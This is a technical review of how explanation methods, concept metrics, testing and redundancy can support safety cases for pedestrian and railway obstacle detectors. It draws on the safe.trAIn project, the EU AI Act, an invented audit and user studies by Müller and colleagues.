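A list of features has to fit into the larger safety argument. Schwalbe builds a template for this argument from the known ways neural networks fail. The template uses Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that breaks a safety claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one.

One main goal is for the network to perform safely on an approximation of the world it will operate in. The developer argues for this by going through the relevant attributes, such as night, rain and small objects, and their combinations. The table of pedestrian features would belong in this argument.

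Another goal is for the network to remain stable under disturbances, including deliberate attacks, realistic noise, and sensor changes such as a shift in the camera's position.

Concept-level explanations support the remaining goal, that the network uses relevant concepts and combines them correctly. Schwalbe gives the example of a network that has not learned to associate heads with people, so it would miss anyone hidden up to the neck. To look for such faults, the developer checks whether the network uses the concepts and rules that experts wrote down in advance. The developer also extracts the concepts and rules the network has learned and has people judge whether they make sense.

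The template shows which claim a concept score supports. A good score for "head" is evidence that the network uses relevant concepts, but not that it can handle fog. The template cannot guarantee that the safety argument is complete, because its main goals cover only the types of failure researchers have identified so far, and its argument over "all pre-defined concepts" covers only the concepts someone has defined.

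### safe.trAIn: a safety case for a driverless train

From January 2022 to March 2025, a consortium led by Siemens tried out much of this in the German research project safe.trAIn. The consortium developed an obstacle detection system for a driverless regional train and an example safety case. The system had to detect people and large obstacles on the track, according to Siemens Mobility's final report, *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug* (Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß). The consortium wanted to show how a safety case could be built rather than produce a complete one.

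Railway rules are a greater obstacle to machine learning than those for cars. EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, recommends against machine learning at all four safety integrity levels, which define how reliable a safety function must be. A developer who uses it anyway must justify the choice for the particular application.

The safety argument starts from a "landscape of AI safety concerns", a list of 22 problems specific to AI. Zeller and Schnitzer of Siemens describe a procedure in which the team breaks each concern down into goals for the particular train, then sets verifiable requirements, usually a measurement with a threshold. The team chooses a method for producing the evidence and assigns that method to a phase of development. It must show that every concern is sufficiently under control.

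Concern 15 is "lack of explainability". Zeller and Schnitzer count it among the concerns that existing methods can address, and cite a general survey of interpretability methods. They could not show that four other concerns were under control: the gap between synthetic and real images, unreliability in corner cases, uncertainty, and changes in the data during operation. A person almost completely hidden by a signal box would be a typical corner case.

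The assessors were less satisfied with the explanations. Three of Germany's technical inspection organisations, TÜV Rheinland, TÜV NORD and TÜV SÜD, took part in the project. TÜV Rheinland's final report, *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (Röhrig, 2025), lists three areas in which the argument was not yet convincing: the choice of acceptance criteria and thresholds, whether the tests were representative and statistically significant, and the heatmaps, whose evaluation depends heavily on subjective interpretation.

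This criticism is fundamental because a heatmap without a threshold isn't a verifiable requirement. A developer could require, for instance, that no more than 25% of the positive relevance for a detected person lie outside the person's outline. That would remove some of the subjectivity, but nobody knows whether a detector at 20% is safer than one at 30%. Zeller and Schnitzer concede that a concern's effect on the safety of the whole system is sometimes unclear, and that experts must then set the threshold by judgement.

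Part of the difficulty was that the project had few ways to measure explanations. In *safe.trAIn*, the report by the Fraunhofer research institutes, Weiß, Drabek and colleagues found that the partners were using very few explainability metrics at the start. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn* describes ScrutinAI, one of the tools the institutes contributed, which helps people inspect a network's results visually and look for systematic weaknesses. Such a tool can reveal that a network often misses people in a certain group of images, but it may not show why.

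The system was not ready for use either. TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* reports that it did not reach the required detection range of 600 metres. With the camera from the car example, an adult at that distance would be less than 3 pixels high, so a train needs much longer lenses or other sensors. TÜV Rheinland and TÜV NORD considered the general approach promising but wanted a more complete and thorough implementation.

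According to Röhrig, assessors of conventional software mostly check whether the developer has followed the rules, but for machine learning they have to judge an argument written for one particular system, and the result depends heavily on their own expertise. The project added a "section 2½" to the technical safety report for dangerous errors that tests had revealed but developers could not fix. Developers often can't change a network's behaviour in one situation without unwanted effects elsewhere. A concept ranking could help here because it may show which other classes depend on the same channels.

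Driverless operation is still some way off. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Vehicle Conversion AutomatedTrain* (2026) describes a converted German commuter train on which an obstacle detection system can run passively. A qualified driver is in charge, and the train is not authorised to run without one on the national network.

### What experts expect of explanations in certification

Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts in AI, explainability and certification. The interviews suggest that explanations help during development because they can reveal biases and failures. Fresz and colleagues expect explanations to have only a limited effect on certification, because it relies on complete and correct information about a system, which an explanation may not provide. An incorrect explanation could even do harm by adding false evidence to the safety case.

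This fits the experience of safe.trAIn. A misleading heatmap may only waste some of a developer's time, but an assessor who accepts one may approve an unsafe system. With only 15 interviews, the study can show which arguments experts make, but not how common each view is.

Fresz, Brajovic and Huber (2025), summarizing two studies with practitioners, expect certification to rely mainly on examining how a developer built the system, with explanations and formal verification as aids. A TU Chemnitz study of railway applications puts more weight on explanations, and finds that proof of functional safety is closely tied to the AI's explainability. The two positions are compatible if explainability makes functional safety easier to prove but current methods don't yet make AI explainable enough.

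### Making the system safe without explaining the network

There is a strong case that a detector doesn't have to be understandable if another part of the system reliably catches its errors. The engineering company CLEARSY takes this position in *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026), which is based on a study for the International Union of Railways. For example, when a neural network outputs that the track ahead is free, an independent controller checks this against fixed rules about the geometry of the rails, including their gauge, their curvature and whether they run parallel. The safety argument relies only on the controller, which engineers can analyse like any other software.

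This works well for rails because they have a known shape. Such rules are harder to write for pedestrians, who can stand, crouch or be half hidden behind a car. Even on a railway, a person could stand beside the track without hiding any part of either rail. CLEARSY presents a proof of concept, so it is not yet known how many dangerous situations the controller would catch in operation.

Redundancy is more widely applicable. Thomas and Conrad consider a single machine-learning component insufficient for most safety-critical applications. They recommend combining several different components, monitoring them during operation, and comparing their results with maps and position data. If two detectors each miss 10% of pedestrians and their errors are independent, both will miss the same person only 1% of the time. But if half of each detector's misses are the same heavily occluded people, both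 will miss the same person just over 5% of the time, even if their other errors are independent. Röhrig therefore asks for a careful analysis of whether different components compensate for each other. This analysis could include comparing the features the two detectors use, so an explanation may be useful even in an argument based on redundancy.

Testing provides the most direct evidence, but it requires many tests. Thomas and Conrad report that safe.trAIn considered a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate for obstacle detection. To show with 95% confidence that a detector fails less often than this, a developer needs 299 independent, representative tests without a single failure. That is feasible for the average over all situations, but showing it separately for each of the 720 combinations in the pedestrian table would take 215,280 tests in total. The average can also hide failures,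 since a detector could miss every crouching person in dark clothes and still stay below 1% overall if such people are rare enough.

A safety case should rely mainly on testing, redundancy and independent monitors, because these address what the system does, while an explanation supports a claim about why it does so. Explanations are most useful for deciding where to test more closely. For example, a detector that relies on pavements to recognise pedestrians needs more tests with people on the road.

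### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 13 of the EU AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output, but the Act does not prescribe an explanation method. Articles 14 and 15 add duties on human oversight, accuracy and robustness. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

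Pavlitska and colleagues count autonomous driving among the high-risk applications with such duties, but the Act applies to cars and trains only indirectly. Article 2(2) exempts products covered by the EU laws listed in Section B of Annex I from most of the Act. These laws include the approval rules for motor vehicles and the directive on railway interoperability. The Act amends them to make the European Commission take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules for AI safety components. Vehicle or railway law will therefore set the binding duties for the manufacturer of a pedestrian detector for cars or trains.

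*How should AI decisions be explained?* (2024) derives requirements for explanation methods from several areas of European and German law, and finds that each area requires different properties. Current methods do not fully meet these requirements. They fall short mainly in the correctness of their explanations and in how confident one can be in them.

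## Can coverage of the relevant input features be shown?

An explanation can account for most of a detector's score and still omit most of what a safety assessor has to examine. Anyone claiming coverage therefore has to specify which items they are counting, whether channels, road features, outputs or situations. The following audit of a pedestrian detector uses all four, with invented numbers.

### One audit, four percentages

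A manufacturer claims that its detector recognises pedestrians by their bodies on city streets with parked cars. An auditor takes 400 labelled pedestrians from street images, of whom the detector finds 340. For each detection, the auditor ranks the 512 channels of a late layer by relevance. The 90 most relevant channels across all 340 detections account for 80% of the attribution, and the auditor studies the reference images for these channels.

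The auditor then checks the 19 values in the table of pedestrian features that engineers derived from the safety requirement. A value counts as matched if some channel or concept vector reliably separates images with that value from images without it. The auditor finds matches for eight values: standing, walking, no occlusion, high contrast, the two larger sizes, road and parked cars.

For each pedestrian, the detector should return a class score and four box coordinates, which makes 2,000 numbers for 400 pedestrians. The auditor has explained 340 of the class scores. The 400 pedestrians fall into 130 of the table's 720 combinations.

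| What the auditor measured | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Score held by the inspected channels | 90 of 512 channels | 80% of the attribution |
| Required features matched to a channel or direction | 8 of 19 | 42% |
| Outputs explained | 340 of 2,000 | 17% |
| Situations sampled at least once | 130 of 720 | 18% |

The manufacturer could truthfully advertise "80% coverage" even though none of the eight matched features describes a pedestrian who is hard to detect. Inspecting another 100 channels might raise the first figure to 95% without adding a match, because the new channels may also respond to heads and torsos. The four percentages have different denominators, so averaging them would be meaningless.

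### Why the whole score can add up without every feature

Layer-wise relevance propagation conserves relevance, so the channels' shares add up to the class score, apart from what biases absorb. Suppose a detector gives a pedestrian on crutches a logit of 2.0, of which 0.9 comes from head channels, 0.6 from torso channels, 0.3 from the kerb and 0.2 from everything else. These shares account for the whole score, but if the detector has learned nothing about crutches, no channel can receive a share for them. Conservation follows from how the rule divides the score, so it would also hold for an untrained detector with random weights.

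Many items on a safety list could not have their own share of the logit. For example, dark clothing at night may slightly weaken every body channel and lower the logit from 3.0 to 2.0. The shares still add up to 2.0, but none of them is labelled "low contrast".

### Completeness scores

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, ask whether a set of concepts holds enough information to reproduce a classifier's predictions. They replace a layer's activations with concept scores, train a function that turns those scores back into activations, and let the rest of the network classify the result. The completeness score is

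completeness = (accuracy from concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing).

If the network is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 50% of the time, and predictions from the concepts alone are right 82% of the time, completeness is (82 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 0.8. Yeh and colleagues use the Shapley value to divide this score among the concepts, either for all classes together or for one class at a time.

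The completeness score measures concepts against the network's own accuracy. If the network misses every wheelchair user, a set of concepts that leads to the same misses can still score 1.

It is also an average over images, so rare concepts hardly count. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) works out the main term for a single yes/no concept and a yes/no prediction, coded as +1 and −1:

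S = ½ + ½ · Σ |average prediction when the concept has value ℓ| · (share of images with value ℓ)

The sum runs over the concept's two values, present and absent. Suppose the network reports a person in half of all images, and 1% of the images show crutches, always with a person the network recognises. The concept "crutches" then scores 0.51, compared with 0.50 when no concept is used. An analyst who wants a high completeness score therefore has almost no reason to include it.

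### The guarantees of September 2026

The framework that Kůr and colleagues published in September 2026 compares concepts with the network's outputs instead of the correct labels. An encoder turns a layer's activations into concept values, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from them. Three errors follow, each a root mean square over the images:

- The reconstruction error RE is the difference between the original and the rebuilt activations.
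- The fidelity error FE is the difference between the network's output and its output from the rebuilt activations.
- The model completeness error MCE is the smallest error that any function of the concept values could achieve in predicting the output.

The main theorem states that

MCE ≤ FE ≤ L · RE,

where L is the largest factor by which the rest of the network can amplify a change in the activations. If L is 2 and RE is 0.1, the output error is at most 0.2. This limits the average, not the single case. Among 100 images, one could be wrong by 2.0 if the other 99 were exact, and an error of 2.0 in a logit can turn a confidence of 0.88 into 0.5.

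The error for contributions is at most FE plus an additivity error. The additivity error is zero if the output is a linear function of the concepts plus a constant. Whether a detector meets the assumptions depends on which output the analyst explains.

| Assumption | Does a detector meet it? |
|---|---|
| The output is a fixed number of values | Yes for the class logit of one candidate box, no for the final list of boxes |
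| L is finite | Yes for the convolutional layers up to that logit, though L may be very large. No after a confidence threshold or non-maximum suppression, where a tiny change can delete a box |
| A decoder can rebuild the layer | Yes for a sparse autoencoder, no for separately learned concept vectors such as "leg" |
| Contributions add up exactly | Only with a linear decoder in the last layer of the head |
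| If they don't, the gradient changes smoothly | Not with ReLU activations, whose gradient jumps |

The third row matters most to an assessor. The guarantees apply to concepts discovered by an algorithm, not to the human-chosen concepts used in safety requirements. Kůr and colleagues add that the meaning of the discovered concepts needs separate evaluation. For example, treating a layer's 512 channels as 512 concepts reconstructs the layer perfectly, so the completeness error is zero even if nobody has named any of the concepts.

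Kůr and colleagues tested the bounds on a ResNet-50 image classifier with five kinds of encoder and decoder, and all the bounds held. The fidelity error was about a quarter of its bound just before the final layer and about a tenth after the last main block. With a nonlinear decoder, the bound on the attribution error was between about 1,700 and 2,700. This is hundreds of times the actual error and far too loose to support a claim about a logit of 2.0.

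### Units that respond to missing concepts

Attribution methods usually identify evidence that is present in the image. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies units that encode the absence of a concept, which it defines as units whose activation falls when the concept is added to the image. Such a unit needs a negative connection to something that detects the concept, plus another source of activation.

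Suppose a channel in a pedestrian detector adds 2.0 for an upright torso and subtracts 1.5 for a wheel. Its activation is 2.0 for someone standing and 0.5 for someone in a wheelchair. In the ranking for the standing person, the channel appears to represent "upright torso". An attribution for that image can't show the negative effect of wheels because the image contains none, and the reference images with the highest activations won't show wheels either.

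Hesse and colleagues propose two changes to the usual methods. One is to compute the attribution for a class on images of other classes and look for negative values. The other is to collect the image patches that activate each unit least.

They tested this on ImageNet classifiers. For each channel in the last layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a 48 × 48 pixel patch into a random corner of each. The table shows the average activation.

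| Patch | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| One of the channel's least activating patches | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The effect was statistically significant in all 512 channels of VGG-19, 2,036 of the 2,048 in ResNet-50, and 615 of the 768 neurons in the vision transformer ViT-B/16, but it was not always large. In the two middle blocks of ResNet-50, the patches lowered the average only from 0.24 to 0.18 and from 0.45 to 0.38, compared with random patches.

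To test whether predictions change too, Hesse and colleagues pasted eight of these patches around the border of each correctly classified image, choosing them for the most important channel in that image. The prediction changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch that suppresses one class may also be evidence for another. When they allowed the patches only to lower activations, the prediction changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches. The second comparison is the fairer estimate of how much absence matters, though still conservative because they chose the patches for a single channel.

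In an experiment with photographs of skin lesions, every benign lesion in the training set came with a coloured patch, and the network learned to rely on it. Penalising the network for using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign raised its accuracy on unbiased images from 51% to 77%. But when malignant lesions carried the patch instead, the network recognised only 17% of them, apparently because it still used the absence of a patch as evidence of malignancy. Penalising both uses raised this figure to 43%, and raised accuracy on unbiased images to 81%, the same as for a network trained without the bias.

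Hesse and colleagues did not test detectors. An auditor could compute the "pedestrian" attribution on images of wheelchair users, cyclists and people with prams. The auditor could also paste wheels next to standing pedestrians and check whether their scores fall.

### Missed pedestrians have no box to explain

The final list has no class score for the 60 missed pedestrians, so the auditor has to choose a candidate inside the detector for each one. In an invented example of a pedestrian behind a parked car, with a confidence threshold of 0.5, the choices might be these.

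| Candidate | Overlap with the true box | Confidence | Overlap × confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| C, another pedestrian's box | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

Choosing by overlap gives A, choosing by the product gives B, and choosing by confidence would select a detection of the wrong person. A and B may rely on different channels. The auditor should fix the selection rule in advance and check whether neighbouring candidates lead to the same conclusion. If the detector has two heads, as YOLO26 does, the candidates must come from the head that the car uses.

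The cause of each miss also matters. Suppose 38 of the 60 missed pedestrians had candidate boxes with low class scores, and 14 had confident boxes in the wrong place. The other eight had good boxes that non-maximum suppression deleted because they overlapped a neighbour's box. Explaining the class score for one of those eight would produce the expected concepts, such as heads and torsos, but the auditor would not learn why the detector missed the pedestrian.

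For the 38 low scores, comparing the photograph with an edited version is more useful than a ranking, because a ranking leaves out missing evidence. When the auditor edits the car out of the photograph, the logit rises from −0.4 to 1.6. If leg channels account for 1.2 of this 2.0 increase, car-door channels for 0.5 and all others for 0.3, most of the reduction in the original logit came from the hidden legs.

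Adding these 38 class scores raises the share of explained outputs from 17% to 19%. Nearly all the unexplained outputs are box coordinates. A nearest candidate is also not always available, since Florez-Zela found that some pedestrians have no sufficiently overlapping box even at a very low threshold. A candidate with a confidence of 0.001 has a logit of −6.9, and its explanation may show only that the detector found very little.

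Concept vectors can respond even where the detector returns no box, so fuzzy-logic rules can flag some misses. Schwalbe's *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* (2022) includes the rule "Limbs usually belong to a person". In a common form of the logic, the rule's truth value is 1 − limb × (1 − person). A limb score of 0.9 and a person score of 0.1 give 0.19, which is low enough that the region should be checked. The rule works only if the layer still represents the limb, so it can't catch a pedestrian whom the network has overlooked entirely.

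### Smallest sufficient and necessary sets

A ranking does not show which concepts together are enough for a detection. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for two kinds of concept set. An abductive explanation is a set that preserves the prediction when the analyst erases all other concepts from the activations. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the prediction. Both must be minimal, with no superfluous concepts.

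If a detector can recognise a pedestrian from either the head or the legs, the abductive explanations are {head} and {legs}, and the contrastive explanation is {head, legs}. These sets show the redundancy, which erasing one concept at a time would hide.

A vocabulary of 150 concepts has about 10⁴⁵ subsets. To make the search feasible, Canizales and colleagues assume monotonicity, which means that restoring an erased concept never overturns the original prediction. Checking a set then takes only one run of the last part of the network. They report evidence for the assumption in their classifiers, but a unit that encodes the absence of a concept could violate it. In the earlier example, restoring "wheel" lowers the pedestrian score. An auditor would have to test the assumption on the detector before calling any set sufficient.

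The experiments used image classifiers and vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts. For most of the behaviours studied, such as correctly recognising cats, ten or fewer explanations covered all the images, meaning that at least one explanation applied to each image. Canizales and colleagues had already excluded images whose prediction the erasure method could not preserve even with every concept in place.

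Many explanations were only partly plausible. One of the most widely applicable concept sets for ships was "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". The explanation doesn't show whether the classifier uses something sausage-like in pictures of ships or the vector for "sausage" stands for something else. It also can't include concepts outside the analyst's vocabulary, so a minimal set is minimal only relative to that vocabulary.

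### Searching for violations of a rule

An auditor can also try to prove a claim wrong. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose searching for small image changes that break a rule about concepts. Their example is "red and octagonal implies stop sign". For pedestrians, the rule could be "head and leg imply person", and the auditor would search for an altered image in which the network's concept outputs still indicate a head and a leg but its person score is too low.

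An ordinary adversarial attack only has to stop the network from detecting the person, which it could do by suppressing detection of the head and leg as well. Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that their stricter condition never allows more outputs than the ordinary one. They describe this as a smaller search space, but having fewer acceptable outputs may also make a successful attack harder to find. They plan tests on image classifiers, but theirs is a position paper with no experimental results yet.

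One violation refutes the rule for this network if the concept outputs were correct. Failing to find a violation is much weaker evidence that the rule holds, because a different search method or starting image might have led to one.

### How much of a unit its name covers

In the audit, eight features counted as matched, but a match can be poor. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) uses three measures of how well a label fits the places where a unit is active. Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 pixels, the label "leg" applies to 500, and the two overlap on 200.

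- Activation coverage is the share of the active area that the label accounts for, here 200/1,000, or 20%.
- Detection accuracy is the share of the labelled area on which the unit is active, here 200/500, or 40%.
- Intersection over union is 200/1,300, or 15%.

The figures for real units are similar or worse. La Rosa and Gilpin searched for the best label of up to three concepts for each of 512 units in a ResNet-18 scene classifier. For the strongest activations, the labels had an average activation coverage of 21% and a detection accuracy of 14%. In a bird species classifier, the figures were 19% and 13%. Some mismatch is unavoidable because the activation maps are much coarser than the images, but about four fifths of the area with the strongest activations lay outside the regions matching the label.

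The label a unit gets also depends on which concepts are on the list. When La Rosa and Gilpin examined the bird classifier with pictures of rooms and streets, for which human labels existed, the best-fitting names included "pool table". In the scene classifier, one unit was labelled "trade name" until they added a better fit, "shop window", to the list. Similarly, if "crutch" were not on the list, a channel that responds to crutches would get the name of the listed concept that overlaps it most, perhaps "pole".

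### Choosing situations by risk

The fourth measure, the share of situations sampled, does not require an explanation. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) describes a protocol from CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, for deciding which images to examine first. Engineers define risk slices, such as night scenes or pedestrians near vehicles, and give each a weight based on severity, frequency, difficulty and the danger of overreliance. An image's risk score is the sum of the weights of the slices it falls into. For example, an image of a small pedestrian (0.15) near a vehicle (0.23) scores 0.38.

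Hüger applied this to YOLOv8n, the smallest YOLOv8 detector, on 1,000 street images and selected the 200 images with the highest scores. The detector missed at least one pedestrian in a risk slice in 98.5% of them, compared with 34.0% of 200 random images and 35.0% of images selected by a simple set of human rules.

The increase is less impressive than it looks because the measure counts only images in a risk slice. Only 366 of the 1,000 images were in one, so a random selection could be expected to reach at most about 37%, and it came close. The detector also missed 95.5% of pedestrians in the random set, so failures were easy to find anywhere. A fairer comparison would draw the random images from those 366.

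The protocol's reporting rule is more useful to an assessor. Each result must be reported with the slices that have too few images to support a conclusion. The pool had only two night images and three with glare. The selection included both night images but none with glare, so Hüger warns against applying the results to such conditions.

### What 300 cases without a failure can support

If a detector handles about 300 independent cases without a failure, its failure rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence, because a detector that fails in 1% of cases would pass all 300 with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A single failure among the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

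The same reasoning works for claims about features. To test whether the detector depends on pavement, the auditor replaces the pavement with road in images of 300 different pedestrians. If the detector still finds every pedestrian, it depends on the pavement in fewer than about 1% of such cases, regardless of what the channel ranking contains.

Both statements hold only for the distribution the cases came from. If the 300 cases are video frames of ten pedestrians, the auditor has closer to ten independent cases, and the limit rises to 26%. If nine of the 300 people are crouching, the limit for crouching people is 28%. Images chosen for their high risk can't support a limit for ordinary traffic, because they are not a random sample of it.

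### "No unit found" and "feature not used"

In the audit, 11 features still have no matching unit. A missing match does not prove that the detector ignores the feature, so the auditor has to change the feature in the image and check whether the detection changes.

| | Changing the feature alters the detection | Changing it has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unit found | The detector uses the feature, and removing the unit can test whether this is the route | The detector represents the feature but doesn't need it here |
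| No unit found | The feature matters in a way that the analysis missed | No sign of use in the images tested |

The auditor covers parts of pedestrians with cars, darkens their clothes, shrinks them and swaps the background. Detections change for five of the 11 features: the three kinds of occlusion, low contrast and the smallest size. Nothing in the ranking had suggested these effects. Medium contrast, pavement and shop windows make no difference, as the manufacturer had hoped.

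The remaining poses are crouching, lying and sitting in a wheelchair. Editing a standing person into one of these poses would look unnatural, so the auditor collects daylight photographs of 300 different people in each pose. The detector finds all 300 wheelchair users but misses 21 of the crouching people and 48 of those lying down.

The auditor can accept the result for wheelchair users in daylight without finding a wheelchair channel, because a detector that recognises them by head and torso doesn't need one. The 69 misses go back to the developer, who can compare the nearest candidates with successful detections in the same poses to decide which training images to add.

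## Do people draw the right conclusions? Experiments with railway scenes

An auditor has to infer what the network uses from a handful of a channel's reference images, and may infer wrongly even if the ranking behind the images is faithful. In its discussion of railway applications, *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites ISO 22989, an AI terminology standard, which defines explainability as the ability to express the important factors behind a result "in a way that humans can understand". A correct explanation that people misread does not meet this definition.

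The psychologist Romy Müller at TU Dresden studies how people read such explanations. The experiments are part of XRAISE (Explainable AI for Railway Safety Evaluations), a project that Germany's Federal Railway Authority is funding from 2024 to 2026. According to TU Dresden's *New project* (2023), XRAISE investigates how explanations can improve the safety evaluation of AI, such as a system that must distinguish a shadow from a child playing on the tracks.

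### How to read a set of concept images

In two of the experiments, participants see a photograph of someone near railway tracks and a simulated AI's decision, either "dangerous" or "not dangerous". The simulated AI acts as a classifier because it gives the whole image one label. Participants also see five concept images, other pictures that supposedly activate the AI in a similar way. These images resemble the reference images that Achtibat and colleagues collect for a channel.

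When the person in the photograph is close to the tracks, the AI has apparently used the distance if all five concept images also show people close to the tracks, and ignored it if some of the images show people further away. The images can also point to features that should not matter. If all five have the same shed in the background, they suggest that the AI relies on the shed and may fail elsewhere.

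With a real network, the reader would also have to know how common each feature is in the dataset. If half of all images show a feature, five random images will all show it only 3% of the time (0.5⁵). But if 90% of the images show daylight, five random images will all show it 59% of the time, so a set of daylight images is weak evidence that the network uses daylight. The network may also use a feature that varies across the reference images, because these usually represent one channel and another channel may respond to that feature. Müller avoided these problems by choosing the images by hand, so the simple rule holds by design.

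### Generalisations and mistakes get the same rating

An AI that understands why a situation is dangerous should ignore details that don't affect the danger. Someone on the tracks is in danger whether walking or standing, so a good set of concept images might show people doing various things there. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (XAI stands for explainable AI), Müller (2025) tested whether people appreciate this kind of generalisation.

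The 33 participants came from the university's participant pool and each completed 60 trials. In every trial, they first said whether the AI's decision was correct. They then saw the concept images and answered "How well has the AI done its job?" on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the five kinds of concept images, with examples for a photograph of someone walking on the tracks.

| Concept images | Example | Mean rating |
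|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalisation | People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation to the tracks | People walking on, beside or away from tracks | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People in blue jeans, with no tracks | 31.9 |

Müller expected generalisations to score as high as precise sets and higher than sets with the wrong action. Instead, they scored significantly lower than precise sets and about the same as sets with the wrong action. Some participants noticed the variety, but when they mentioned it in their written explanations, they almost always criticised it. They sometimes complained that the images were too imprecise, but never that they were too precise.

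Their preference for precision is partly reasonable, because a person's actions affect how much danger they are in. Someone lying on the tracks can't get out of the way as quickly as someone walking. The instructions also did not explain why an AI should generalise.

Whether participants agreed with the AI's decision affected their ratings even more than the concept images did. For "dangerous" decisions, the AI averaged 44.3 when participants agreed with it but saw irrelevant concept images, and 40.7 when they disagreed but saw precise ones. For "not dangerous" decisions, the averages were 50.5 and 33.1. Participants therefore rated an AI that was right for a bad reason higher than one that was wrong for a good reason. This is a problem for safety assessment. Ordinary tests already expose wrong decisions, so assessors need explanations mainly to find correct decisions made for bad reasons.

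### A background that should not matter

In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) added a clearly irrelevant feature, the background. They took all their images at a railway testing facility, where the backgrounds differed only in appearance. The concept images could match the photograph in four features: the person's distance to the tracks, the direction the person faced, the person's action, and the background. Each feature was either "same", meaning all five concept images matched the photograph in that feature, or "varied", meaning only two or three did. The 59 participants each completed 128 trials, eight for each combination of same and varied features.

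This time, an instruction video warned participants about concept images that were too similar. It gave the example of an AI that recognises dogs, where very similar concept images raise doubts about whether the AI would recognise other pictures.

| Feature | Rating when the same | Rating when varied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
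| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 (not significant) |

The participants paid attention to the images, since the differences for the three relevant features were all significant and largest for distance. But anyone who applied the video's warning to the background should have given lower ratings when the background stayed the same. Only five of the 59 participants rated varied backgrounds higher by at least 5 points. Fourteen rated the same background higher by at least that much, and for the other 40 the difference was less than 5 points.

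Müller and Klausing also looked separately at overfitting, in which an AI uses irrelevant features as well as relevant ones, and shortcut learning, in which it uses irrelevant features instead. When all three relevant features stayed the same, the background made no difference, so participants did not penalise overfitting. Müller and Klausing conclude that participants even rewarded shortcut learning, because participants sometimes preferred a constant background when the distance varied.

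The evidence for such a reward is weak. The preference appeared in only two of the eight combinations of the other features, and was barely significant in one of them. In both, the action still matched the photograph. The background made no significant difference in the clearest case of a shortcut, where distance, direction and action all varied and only the background stayed the same. The study is therefore good evidence that most participants were indifferent to the background, but much weaker evidence that they wanted the AI to use it.

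### Judging the danger instead of the detector

Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have judged whether each feature mattered to the danger, which is an easier question than the intended one of what the AI had learned. Someone who does this will ignore the background because it doesn't affect whether a train could hit the person.

People made a similar substitution when they judged a simulated detector that gave no explanations. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) reports three experiments in which people watched short image sequences with a red highlight over every person the AI had detected. A video told them that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not judge danger.

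In one experiment, 33 participants rated 48 sequences. On average, sequences with perfect detection scored 95.0, those in which the AI missed people who were hard to see scored 66.2, and those with obvious misses scored 53.9. Where the missed person stood affected the ratings most. When the AI missed someone who was hard to see, the rating was 36.3 if the person was close to the train and in its path, and 81.9 if the person was far away and outside its path.

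Part of that gap may be justified, because a nearby person is usually easier to detect. But among people less than 40 metres away, misses outside the train's path scored 68.6, 32 points more than misses in its path, and distance can't explain this difference. The other two experiments had similar results.

Giving more weight to people in danger is a poor way to evaluate a detector, though it makes sense for a whole train, where failing to detect someone on the tracks can be fatal. A detector that misses a crouching person on a distant platform may also miss one on the tracks, but an auditor who gives the platform scene a rating of 80 has little reason to investigate the miss.

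### Studies in which explanations helped

The user study of Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) was more encouraging, because CRP explanations helped people judge whether a black border had influenced a classifier. Achtibat and colleagues recruited members of the public through an online platform, so their participants were no more expert than Müller's. Participants did best with the CRP explanations but rated them the least clear of all the methods.

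People were right 89% of the time when the border mattered and 73% of the time when it did not, but at those rates they would still raise many false alarms in an audit. If 10 of 100 classifiers relied on a border, people would flag about 9 of those 10, but also about 24 of the other 90, so only about a quarter of their warnings would be correct.

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (*Nature*, 2 September 2026) tested explanations in a real self-driving car. Their Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) explains the planner, the network that chooses the car's path, rather than an object detector. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled driving scenes and inserted it into the middle of an existing planner. CW-Net turns the planner's internal values into named concepts, such as "close to cyclist",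 and the last part of the planner has to choose the path from those concepts. A display shows the same concepts to the person in the car.

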